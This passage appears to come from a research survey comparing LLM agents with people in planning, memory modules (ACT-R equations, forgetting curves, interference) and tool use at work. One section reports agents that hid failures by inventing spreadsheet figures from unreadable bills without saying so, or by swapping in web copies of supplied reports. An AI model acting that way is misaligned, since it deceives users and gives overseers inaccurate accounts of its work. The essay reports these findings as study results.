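People also limit how far ahead they look. In a 2012 experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, participants chose sequences of moves that brought gains and losses. They tended to stop considering a sequence when they reached a large loss, even if later gains would have made up for it. MAP also looks only a short way ahead, because Mondal and colleagues set its search to two moves. One move gave worse results, and three required more computation without a clear improvement. Unlike the participants, MAP doesn't cut its search short when the first move looks bad.

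Habit is a third influence on people's choices. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues showed this in 2011 with a game in which each of two first choices usually led to a different second stage, but occasionally led to the other one. If that unusual result brought a reward, a habit-like rule would favour repeating the first choice, while a player who planned ahead would switch to the option that usually led to the rewarding stage. People's choices showed a mixture of both patterns.

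Devstral-small's preference for reproducing bugs before patching them looks like a habit in this sense, because it persisted when the instructions changed. But people can strengthen or weaken a habit with practice, whereas the models in these studies had fixed weights, so only the text in the prompt could change what they did during a run. An agent might repeat an action because earlier examples of it filled the prompt, and clearing the prompt would remove that habit at once.

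People can also allow for their own behaviour when they plan. Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues describe planning as anticipating both future circumstances and one's own behaviour in them (*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition in other primates*). Someone who often forgets the last errand might put it first. Likewise, if a planner had information that the acting model tended to skip reproducing the bug, it could require a failing test before the patch. None of the experiments here checked whether agents' plans include such allowances.

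### Departures that would separate agents from people

How often an agent departs from its plan is weak evidence of whether it plans like a person. The cause of each departure and what happened afterwards are more informative.

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs, whose reports were likely to show where the fault was, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. A human programmer could reasonably do the same. The resemblance would be stronger if GPT-5 mini also went back to reproduce a bug that turned out to be harder than it looked. To test this, researchers could give programmers and agents bug reports that clearly name the wrong file, and record how soon each group tries to reproduce the bug.

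DeepSeek-R1's formatting failures look much less human. A programmer might object to an incomplete checklist or follow it badly, but would not usually forget how to enter a command because someone had added a line asking for a summary. Experimenters could test for such effects by rewording a plan without changing its meaning. If this changed an agent's actions far more than people's, something in the plan other than its advice would be affecting the agent.

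Interruptions would help distinguish forgetting from the effects of a long prompt. If a person and an agent both stop halfway through a plan and do nothing for an hour, the person may forget a step, but the agent will resume from the same text. If both instead read 50 pages of irrelevant logs, both may lose track. An agent whose lapses depend on the amount of text, and never on the time that has passed, is not forgetting in the way a person does, even if a reminder helps them both.

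Another test is whether an agent revises the rest of its plan after departing from it. A shopper who finds bread at the chemist can cross the bakery off the list, unless there is another reason to go there. An experimenter could arrange for an agent to complete a later step early by accident, then see whether it drops that step or repeats it. Repeating it would suggest that the agent was working through text without keeping track of what was left to do. People sometimes make that mistake too, so the experiment would also need people to do the same task, some of them while interrupted or distracted. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Oota and colleagues ran their tasks with people.

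## Memory modules compared with human memory

An agent can resume an interrupted plan only while the plan's text is still in its prompt, so jobs that run for days depend on stores outside the prompt. Engineers often name these stores after parts of human memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such stores, describes current designs as borrowing labels from cognitive science. Some recent systems also borrow equations, which are easier to check than labels because psychologists have long compared them with how people remember and forget.

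### What the labels refer to

Besides the context window, an agent can have records that the scaffold retrieves from a store, summaries of text that has grown too long, and stored skills, which are reusable instructions or programs.

| Part of the agent | Human memory system | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Short-term or working memory | It can hold hundreds of thousands of words, while people hold about four items |
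| Retrieved records | Episodic memory for events, semantic memory for facts | The store returns the same text each time, while people partly reconstruct what happened |
| Summaries | Gist memory, or consolidation during sleep | A model writes the summary at a moment the scaffold chooses |
| Stored skills | Procedural memory | The model usually has to read the skill before using it |

The names of memory modules are a poor guide to how they work. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes MemGPT, a 2023 system that moves text between the context window and an outside store, much as an operating system moves data between main memory and disk. MemGPT does a similar job to systems with psychological names, but its designers took their analogy from computers.

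Labels borrowed from human memory fit stored skills least well. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a memory system for coding agents, a program turns patterns from past sessions into written instructions and adds up to 1,500 tokens of them to the prompt at the start of each session. Bhardwaj calls this implicit memory. But in people, implicit memory lets a cyclist balance without being able to explain how. This system stores something closer to a page of instructions for a new cyclist. A change to the model's weights would be a better counterpart to implicit memory, and CoALA counts the weights as procedural memory.

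### ACT-R's equations for remembering and forgetting

In ACT-R, whose control cycle retrieves one chunk at a time, every chunk in long-term memory has an activation. Its first component is base-level activation, which reflects past use. Innerebner, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules*, give it as

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−*d*).

Here *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th use and *d* is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set to 0.5. Every past use contributes to the sum, and recent uses contribute most. If nothing else affects activation, so that *A* = *B*, the time needed to retrieve the chunk is

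*T* = *F*e^−*A*,

where *F* is a latency factor that converts activation into seconds.

Suppose that 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago, a programmer recalled the command that runs a library's tests. With *d* at 0.5, each recall contributes one divided by the square root of its age, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Base-level activation is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. With a latency factor of 1 second, retrieval takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 seconds. After 300 more seconds without another recall, the three ages are 304, 325 and 400 seconds. The sum falls to about 0.163, activation to about −1.82, and retrieval takes about 6.1 seconds. Forgetting then slows, with activation falling by only 0.32 in the next 300 seconds, compared with 1.59 in the first 300.

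Retrieval can also fail. Activation fluctuates at random, and ACT-R retrieves a chunk only if its activation is above a threshold τ. The probability of success is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − *A*)/*s*)),

where *s* sets the amount of noise. With a threshold of −2 and *s* at 0.4, the programmer has a 99 per cent chance of recalling the command at first and a 61 per cent chance five minutes later.

The second component of activation comes from whatever the person is attending to. ACT-R calls this spreading activation, and adds it to the first:

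*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ.

*W*ⱼ is the attention given to cue *j*, and *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of its link to chunk *i*. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) explain in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* that this strength is *S* − ln(fanⱼ), where *S* is a maximum and the fan is the number of facts linked to the cue. If a person knows one fact about a lawyer and one about a park, each cue has a fan of 1. If the two cues share a total attention of 1, learning a second fact about each lowers the activation of the original fact by ln 2, or 0.69, which doubles its retrieval time.

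A typical agent's store works very differently. An embedding model converts the query and every record into vectors that represent their meaning, and the store returns the records with the highest cosine similarity to the query:

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) ÷ (|*q*||*m*|).

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) points out that conventional stores of this kind give every record the same weight. Lookup time depends on the number of records, the index and the hardware, but not on past use. A test command saved a year ago and never needed since comes back as quickly as one the agent used a minute ago. An engineer can multiply the similarity score by a weight that decreases the longer a record goes unused, but this changes which records the store returns without changing the lookup time.

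### The memory stream in Generative Agents

The best-known memory module comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which used a version of ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character had a memory stream, a time-stamped list in ordinary English of what it had seen and done. One entry might record that Isabella, who works at the café, is setting out the pastries.

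To choose what a character should recall, the program gave every entry a score that added three numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency was based on 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry, which is 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rated each entry's importance from 1 to 10 when the program created the entry, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance was the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program put as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as would fit.

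Recency and relevance roughly correspond to ACT-R's base-level and spreading activation, but the resemblance is limited. Recency depends only on the last retrieval, so an entry that a character has recalled fifty times gets the same recency score as one recalled once, if the character last recalled both at the same time. ACT-R counts all fifty uses. The 0.995 rule also reduces recency by the same proportion every hour, while forgetting in ACT-R slows down with time.

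The program also created reflections, which are conclusions drawn from several entries. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model read the latest 100 entries and proposed three broad questions about them. The program retrieved entries relevant to each question, and the model wrote conclusions that cited them. The program added these conclusions to the stream, where later reflections could draw on them. In one case, a student called Klaus had to choose someone to spend an hour with. Given only his observations, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he met often but only in passing. He chose Maria when he also had reflections about his own love of research and hers.

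Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of game time. They blocked access to some kinds of memory and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. As a human baseline, crowdworkers watched a replay of a character's life, read its memory stream and answered in its voice. Park and colleagues calculated ratings from the rankings using TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games.

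| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers in the role of the character | 22.95 |
| Agent without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

The module clearly functions as a memory. A character called Abigail could describe her acquaintance Rajiv when she had access to it, but denied knowing him when she didn't. The researchers removed access only for the interviews, so all versions of a character had the same two days of experience.

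The ratings are much weaker evidence of whether the characters remember as people do. If believability measured closeness to human memory, answers written by people should have come first, but they came fourth out of five and did not differ reliably from those of the agent with no memory. Park and colleagues meant the crowdworkers as a basic standard of competence, not as the best that people could do, and evaluators may have preferred ChatGPT's fluent prose. The evaluators also judged only the finished answers, which could show weak equivalence at most.

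The characters' mistakes are more informative. Because the system retrieves memory entries separately, Tom retrieved his intention to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but not the entry in which he had heard about the party. He knew what he would do there but was unsure whether it was happening. Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, an error that came from the model's training text.

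Generative Agents is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved greatly since. But the review *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) credits it with a lasting principle, that the agent manages its own memory, and cites the notes files that coding agents now keep as an example.

### Borrowed forgetting curves

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first measurements of forgetting in 1885, and engineers still use curves named after him. They make agents forget because a store that only grows takes more space and returns more irrelevant and outdated records. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts forgetting methods by whether they discard records that are old, rarely used or unimportant.

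Several systems combine ideas from research on human memory. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) joins ACT-R's base-level activation to an Ebbinghaus curve and marks a record as "pending-forget" once its activation falls below a threshold. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) combines six mechanisms, including consolidation in a "sleep phase" and forgetting through interference between records. SYNAPSE borrows spreading activation, linking records in a graph and passing activation along the links. Records with many links pass less activation along each one, following the logic of ACT-R's fan effect.

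An equation can come from psychology and still produce inhuman forgetting if its parameters don't. Bhardwaj's system gives each record a retention of

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*),

where *t* is the time since the last use and *S* is a strength that grows with use, importance, confirmation and emotional weight. The system treats a record as forgotten when *R* reaches 0.05. Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days. Those used every day ended with a strength of 11.28 hours, compared with 1.69 for those used only once. The order is right, but with a strength of 11.28 a fact passes the 0.05 mark after about 34 hours without use. A person who has used a colleague's name every day for a month doesn't lose it over a weekend. In ACT-R, with *d* at 0.5, the retrieval time for such a fact would rise by only about 13 per cent between 12 and 34 hours after its last use.

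The design in Danig's *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) estimates a record's base-level activation from how often and how recently it has been useful, and how much it stands out. Danig calls the equation an engineering approximation inspired by ACT-R and adds that "it is not a cognitive-equivalence claim".

The design also deliberately departs from ACT-R, in which retrieving a chunk counts as a use and makes it easier to retrieve again. Danig warns that this rule could make an agent keep repeating its errors, because each retrieval of a wrong record would strengthen it. In the proposed system, a record gains strength only if something later confirms its value, such as a successful action. This is sensible engineering, and it would make the agent's memory less like human memory. Danig reports no measurements, so the benefit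 is still a hypothesis.

Developers who do report tests have mostly measured usefulness. *FadeMem* (2026) reports better retrieval on three benchmarks while using 45 per cent less storage. In Bhardwaj's test, SuperLocalMemory correctly answered 70.4 per cent of 304 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. The previous version, which had no forgetting curve, scored 74.8 per cent. Bhardwaj attributes the drop to the new version's larger number of search methods. In *Enhancing Long-term RAG Chatbots with Psychological Models of Memory Importance and Forgetting* (Sumida, 2025), people chatted with three bots for at least two hours each. They were more satisfied when the bot kept emotionally engaging memories and forgot most of the rest.

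These results do not show whether the systems forget what people forget. Testing how well Sumida's participants recalled the conversation would have allowed a direct comparison, but the reported result concerns their satisfaction. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) includes human baselines in its benchmark, but it examines how a language model weighs the evidence in its prompt, not how a separate store keeps and discards records.

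### A four-slot memory and 50 people

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested a memory module against human recall. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks ranged from repeating digits to answering questions about a map that was no longer visible. In the digit task, people repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20 without error. The models were also close to perfect on the other tasks, and asking them to imitate a person with a limited memory made little consistent difference.

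The researchers then built a scaffold called Compactor with a store of four entries, to match the usual estimate of human working memory capacity. The model reads the material and writes labelled notes into the store. If the store is full, it has to overwrite or delete an entry to add another. A second call to the model then answers the question from the notes alone.

Wang and colleagues measured how closely models matched people by comparing their distributions of scores. For each task, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, took the area between the cumulative curves for people and for the model, and subtracted it from 1. If every person scored 0.35 and the model always scored 1, the match would be 0.35. Compactor raised the match on the digit task by up to 0.61, the gain for Qwen3-8B. Its effect was less consistent on tasks that depend on longer-term memory. For Claude Opus 4.6,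 it made no difference on questions about a Wikipedia passage.

A program can fail about as often as people do and still lose information in a different way. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for models told to imitate a limited memory. Those models often changed just one or two digits in the middle, while Compactor often left off the end of the list. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71 per cent of the time for people, 56 per cent for the prompted models and 94 per cent for Compactor. Compactor limits the number of notes but not what the model writes in each one, which may explain part of the difference.

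Examples of human performance helped GPT-5.4 only on the task they came from. It matched people better on a digit task after reading five participants' answers to that task, but not after reading five participants' answers to a word-recognition task. If the examples had given it a general idea of human memory limits, the word-recognition answers should have helped on the digit task too.

### Facts that share a person or a place

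Memory modules pass text to a language model, so what an agent recalls also depends on how the model handles its context. Cao and colleagues tested this handling with experiments that psychologists have used on people. The model read a list of facts, such as that the lawyer is in the park, and then answered yes or no to questions about them. Half the questions recombined people and places from different facts. All the facts were in the prompt, so these experiments tested the model's use of its context window rather than a separate memory store.

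People take longer to recognise a fact when its person or place appears in many other facts, which psychologists call the fan effect. With 32 facts, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent when each person and place appeared once to 91.5 per cent when each appeared twice. Cao and colleagues then raised the fan as high as 20, using invented names for objects and places so that the model could not rely on familiar associations. They put 9,800 questions to it over five runs. Their comparison with two older experiments on people shows how often each group answered yes:

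| Group | Range of fan | Yes to studied pairs | Yes to recombined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97.0% to 98.8% | 16.9% to 52.5% |
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977) | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |
| People (Reder and Ross, 1983) | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |

As the fan (the number of facts that share a concept) rose, GPT-4.1 still recognised the facts it had read but accepted more false combinations. Both groups of people also accepted more of these, but only one group became worse at recognising true combinations.

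The result fits ACT-R poorly, even though the fan effect was central to ACT-R's development. ACT-R predicts that a higher fan will weaken the evidence for a true fact. Cao and colleagues measured that evidence as ln(*P*(yes) ÷ *P*(no)), using the probabilities the model gave to each answer. As fan increased, the average rose slightly for true facts, from 6.6 to 8.3, and rose for false combinations from −4.7 to about 0, where yes and no are equally likely. Another family of theories, called global matching, would predict this pattern. In these theories, a question seems familiar to the extent that it resembles everything studied. The question of whether the doctor is in the park partially matches every fact about the doctor and every fact about the park.

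In each of these runs, the model answered all 1,960 questions in a single conversation, and its rate of accepting false combinations rose from 12.7 per cent in the first block of questions to 64.9 per cent in the last. Much of the confusion therefore built up as the text grew. This doesn't explain the fan effect, because questions with different fans came in random order.

Cao and colleagues also didn't measure response time, which psychologists first used to define the effect. A model that answers with one word does about the same amount of computation whatever the fan, so the slowing seen in people has no obvious counterpart. The experiments show a human-like pattern of errors, but its likely cause differs from the one in ACT-R.

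### Old values and new values

An agent's notes often contain several versions of the same fact, such as a deadline that has moved twice. In people, new information can make older information harder to recall, which psychologists call retroactive interference. Old information can also make newer information harder to recall, which they call proactive interference. In experiments where people learn pairs of items, retroactive interference is usually stronger.

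Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested recall in 39 models. The prompt gave each of 46 categories a value and then kept changing it, for instance from "visual art: impressionism" to "visual art: baroque". At the end, the model had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. With three values per category, accuracy was about 94 per cent on both tests. With 300, the models gave the first value correctly 25 per cent of the time and the latest only 3 per cent. Over the whole range tested, all 39 did better on first values, the reverse of the usual human result. More than half of the errors on the latest value were earlier values from the same category.

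Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the cause is that, in these networks, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so early tokens influence everything that follows. They did not test this explanation, and they had no human participants. The longest prompts contained 13,800 pairs (300 values for each of 46 categories), far more than people learn in memory experiments. On the shortest lists, where the comparison with people is fairest, accuracy was nearly the same under both kinds of interference.

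Some of the scores also look odd. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy as the area under a curve, with a maximum of about 188. The reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 on first values, but both o1 and o4-mini scored 22.0 on latest values. If straight lines join the tested points, a model would score 22.0 if it were always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more. A capable reasoning model is unlikely to fail that suddenly, so a fault in how it answered or how the program read its answers may have contributed. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, so the gap is not always large.

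This weakness gives engineers a good reason to make old records fade. A search by similarity can return last month's deadline alongside the current one, and the model may then choose the wrong one, much as stale notes misled Qwen3-8B in the file-lock study. Removing the old value or marking it as outdated helps whether or not people forget deadlines in the same way.

### False memories and the order of a list

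People who study the words *thread*, *pin*, *eye* and *sewing* often remember seeing *needle*, which was not on the list. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight such 15-word lists. It recognised every studied word, but also accepted 11.4 per cent of the missing theme words, such as *needle*, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like false memory, but the two open models they tested, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every theme word. People made the same kind of error far more often than GPT-4.1 in the 1995 experiments by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott that supplied the lists, accepting the theme words almost as often as words they had really seen.

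Another parallel that Cao and colleagues report is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1's recognition became less accurate as the list of facts grew from 32 to 40, which they count as a match with people. But they also explain that longer lists barely affect people's recognition in well-controlled experiments, and by that standard the model's decline is a difference from people.

People recalling a list usually do best on the first and last words. GPT-4.1 recognised all the words in 12-word lists. The comparison is uneven, because the human pattern is weaker when people only have to recognise the words than when they have to recall them. A perfect score also can't show whether a word's position makes a difference.

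Other language models do favour the beginning and end of a list. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) studied this pattern in Mamba, a type of network that carries a compressed record of earlier text forward as it processes more. It traced the advantage for recent items to a decay built into that record, and the advantage for early items to particular channels in the network. Psychologists explain the same pattern in people by deeper processing of the first items and by the last ones still being in short-term memory. Mamba's decay somewhat resembles a fading short-term memory, but its advantage for early items does not depend on rehearsal, which people may do while waiting for the next word.

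## Tool use and working methods compared with human workers

People make up for limited memory at work by rereading their instructions and taking notes. An agent with the whole job in its prompt has less need to do either, so it may work differently from a person without reasoning differently. Tools can also cause such differences, because a worker who can only click goes about a job differently from one who can only write programs.

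### How a tool call works

Before a model can use a tool, the scaffold has to give the tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the prompt. The model then writes a request in a set format, such as the word "click" with two screen coordinates. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result as text or a screenshot.

In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) gave people and agents 60 everyday computer tasks. One was to turn a spreadsheet of books into a bar chart of how many days each book took to read. An agent with mouse tools would work through the menus, looking at a new screenshot after each click. An agent with a command line could write a short program that reads the file, draws the chart and saves it in one call. It would learn of a missing column from an error message, but it might never see that the title covered the bars.

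*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen-only and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks, with the same goals, starting states and checks for both. The best screen-only agent completed 59.1 per cent of tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2 per cent. When the researchers extended the command-line agent's set of prepared skills, its score rose to 69.3 per cent. Which method did better therefore depended partly on the skills prepared for the command-line agent.

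### Sixteen jobs done by people and agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison with human workers, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company web page. For each task, they hired three qualified freelancers, who could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agents also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human and 64 agent trajectories.

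The raw recordings were hard to compare because, even after the researchers merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, a human recording averaged 981 actions and an agent's averaged 34. They therefore converted both into workflows, or sequences of steps that each have a goal. A program first cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then joined neighbouring pieces that belonged together, described the goal of each piece, and grouped small goals into larger ones. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, the researchers had to infer the actions from the agents' displayed thoughts, which may be incomplete.

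Claude also matched the steps of each pair of workflows, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand. The first measure of alignment is the percentage of steps across both workflows that have a match. One match can cover several steps, so four of a person's five steps might correspond to three of an agent's four. The score would then be 7 ÷ 9, or 78 per cent. The second measure is the percentage of matched steps that come in the same order.

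The main results were 83.0 per cent for matching steps and 99.8 per cent for order. The study's own breakdown gives a less simple picture:

| Workflows compared | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| Any agent and any person | 74.6% |
| An agent that reached the end and a person working without AI | 84.4% |

Agents were about as similar to people as people were to each other, but only if we leave out the agents that got stuck. The match was closer in engineering (90.0 per cent) than in design (72.1 per cent), and the design figure was not reliably above the 50 per cent the researchers treated as chance.

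The figure for order is weak evidence of similar thinking, because the jobs mostly dictate the order; an analysis, for example, has to be done before it can be presented. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that the step descriptions often repeated the user's instruction even when the agent had done something else, such as making up entries it was supposed to copy from receipts. An invented table and a copied one could therefore count as the same step.

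### Programs in place of screens

The two groups differed most clearly in how they carried out each step. People used Excel, PowerPoint and the design program Figma, while agents wrote programs in 93.8 per cent of cases. All four agents could click and type on a screen, but they used code even for visual work. For the company web page, one version of OpenHands wrote HTML and the other drew an image with a Python library.

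The researchers also compared the smaller steps within each matched step. Agents matched 34.9 per cent of these smaller steps when the people also used programs, but only 7.1 per cent when they did not. The choice of tool mattered, though even with similar tools about two-thirds of the smaller steps had no match.

Agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. Some agents hid their failures. One could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning this in its displayed thoughts. Another had trouble with company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for other copies. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that training may encourage invention if it rewards agents for producing a file but does not check how they made it. When they gave an agent a human workflow for the bills as an example,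 it read the bills one at a time and got the spreadsheet right. It had been able to do the work but had not found a suitable method by itself.

On tasks that both people and agents completed, agents took 88.3 per cent less time and 96.4 per cent fewer actions. The second figure overstates the agents' advantage, because one agent action can type a whole file. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' costs don't include the time a person would need to find any figures the agents invented.

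### What later agents do differently

These agents date from 2025, and later ones are much better at using screens. In *OpenComputer* (2026), agents using the screen passed more of 343 shared tasks than a command-line agent did, with GPT-5.4 passing 75.2 per cent, but the command-line agent was much faster. An agent that writes a program today may therefore do so because it is quicker, not because it cannot use the screen.

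In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 30 of the everyday tasks to see where agents and people differ when both use a mouse and keyboard. They labelled each recording at four levels: single actions such as clicks, their effects on the interface, methods such as adding page numbers, and goals. They compared how often short runs of labels occurred. In single actions, an agent scored 42.8 out of 100 for similarity to sighted people, who scored 86.2 with one another. In methods, the scores were 73.5 and 76.8. The agent and the people mostly did the same things with different clicks and keystrokes, although the tasks' instructions already named many of the methods, such as opening a certain file and creating a chart.

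The agents also skipped some things that people did, such as looking for help and closing unneeded windows. One agent had 45 distinct goals and eight sighted people had 86 between them, so comparing the totals is unfair. A better comparison is goals per task, which averaged 1.17 for an agent working through a screen reader and about 1.5 for people.

Agents differ more from people in how they look for information. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents working out what two compiled programs did. The three best models understood the programs about as well as the best people and looked at a similar share of the functions. But on one program, 82.1 per cent of the agents' moves were jumps between functions with no direct link, compared with 6.7 per cent for people. Only 8.0 per cent of the agents' views were of functions they had already seen, compared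 with 85.6 per cent for people. People also renamed functions and added comments as they went, while the best agents never used the tools they had for this.

Everything an agent had read stayed in its prompt, which would explain why it rarely went back or made notes. The interface may explain some of the jumping, since people worked through the analysis software's windows while agents used the same software through 61 text-based tools. The agents' reading habits also depended on the quality of the code the tools returned. When Doria and colleagues had the same tools return the original source code instead of a reconstruction, the agents read far fewer functions (65 per cent instead of 89 per cent on one program) and understood just as much.

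People and agents work differently even when both write code. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 430 human and 207 agent trajectories from seven machine-learning competitions, in which both edited code. People made a major change of direction, such as switching to another kind of model, in 25 per cent of their edits. The agent Codex did so in 9 per cent and MLEvolve in 58 per cent, although both ran on the same language model. The best people returned to an earlier approach in 9 per cent of the versions where this was possible. Codex did so once in all its runs and MLEvolve never did. However, agents had only twelve hours, while people had days or weeks, so agents had less time to find a reason to return to an abandoned idea.

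### Agents and operations research experts

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as delivery routes and staff rotas. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 31 tasks from paid projects and compared their results with human experts' solutions that the clients had already accepted. The agents could ask questions of a simulated client, which supplied facts about the business but no technical advice.

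A solution counted as feasible only if it met every constraint. For tasks that minimised cost, quality was the expert's cost divided by the agent's, so a plan costing 100 would score 90 per cent if the expert's cost 90. The overall score averaged quality across all tasks, with infeasible solutions scoring zero. In the main comparison, Grok 4.6 did best with 86.6 per cent, against 100 for the experts. Its feasible solutions were nearly as good as theirs, at 97.9 per cent, but 11.6 per cent of its attempts broke a constraint.

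*OR-License* also compared the methods in the final solutions:

| Method | Agents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Using a general-purpose solver | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Building a solution by simple rules | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| Listing and checking all the candidates | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| Splitting the problem into smaller ones | 23.2% | 41.9% |
| Narrowing the search with valid limits | 27.3% | 45.2% |
| Aiming at a simpler stand-in objective | 26.4% | 38.7% |

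Experts more often used the structure of a problem to organise the search, while agents more often wrote a direct method for the specific case. The difference in listing candidates is less certain than it looks, because the 3.2 per cent figure represents only one of 31 solutions. The experts may also have had different aims from the agents. An agent scored only on the current data has no reason to make its program work on larger problems, unlike a consultant whose client will run the program every week.

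Between 86.7 and 98.3 per cent of the agents' questions to the client came before they had written any code to solve the problem. Later questions were rare but sometimes more useful. About 71 per cent of those one model asked while checking a complete solution led to a confirmed fix, whereas no model exceeded 37 per cent for its early questions. A good consultant would probably go back to the client after an odd result, but the study has no record of when its experts asked their questions. It therefore shows a weakness in the agents but not how far they differ from people.

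### Difficulties that models passed over

Designers use cognitive walkthroughs to find where newcomers will have trouble with an interface. A participant describes what they would tap and why, and a researcher shows the next screen. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) ran walkthroughs of a language-learning app and a travel app with ten people and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

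| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Distance from the ideal path (0 is identical) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Difficulties mentioned per participant or run | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

People mentioned ten points of difficulty in total, and the models only three. Asked to find a lesson about food and drink, one person saw two plausible options and didn't know which to choose. A model identified the same two, rated one as more likely and tapped it without calling the choice confusing. People also opened several menus just to see what was there, and sometimes misremembered where they had seen something.

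Neither the people nor the models touched the phone, so physical control can't explain the difference in these results. But the researchers had told the models to list every option, rate each one and choose the best, after simpler prompts had produced poor navigation. They also gave the models a full record of the earlier screens, which ruled out the kind of memory slip that misled people. A person with the same checklist and record might have taken a more direct route.

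The models did not hesitate in the same places as people, but they could identify many of the difficulties when asked. In a follow-up, they rated how confusing each screen was as they went through the app. When GPT-4 marked a screen as confusing, the odds that a person had found it difficult were 5.5 to 7.5 times higher. Ratings of single screens, without the rest of the walkthrough, were much less reliable.

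### Creative work in teams

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), human and agent teams of three or six members discussed six problems, including plastic waste and staff turnover. Five people rated the ideas without knowing their source, and each idea's creativity score was its novelty multiplied by its usefulness. The 4,541 ideas from agent teams averaged 0.297 and the 341 from human teams averaged 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. The agents' ideas were much more novel (0.532 compared with 0.309) and about equally useful.

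Teamwork explains only a small part of this lead. Single agents already averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, and discussion raised these scores by much less than the gap between agents and people. Increasing a team from three members to six did not help either group.

Hu and colleagues also represented the meaning of each contribution to a discussion as a vector and traced the path from one to the next. Wide-ranging discussions produced more creative ideas in both human and agent teams. Human teams did better when each remark followed closely from the last, even as the discussion often changed direction. Close links between remarks made no difference for agent teams, which did better when they covered varied ideas by a short path. One possible reason is that people have to follow a conversation as it happens, while a model reads the whole transcript before each contribution. The researchers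 did not test this explanation. The path measures accounted for only 8.6 per cent of the variation in the agents' creativity and 11.6 per cent in people's.

### Different reasoning or different equipment

Equipment can greatly change the actions people take without much changing their methods. In the study of everyday tasks, blind participants, who worked entirely from the keyboard with a screen reader, spent 70.8 per cent of their actions on navigation, compared with 39.7 per cent for sighted participants. Yet the two groups' methods were nearly as similar to each other as methods within each group. The difference in actions is therefore weak evidence that blind people reason differently about a spreadsheet, and the agents' unusual clicks and scripts are equally weak evidence about their reasoning.

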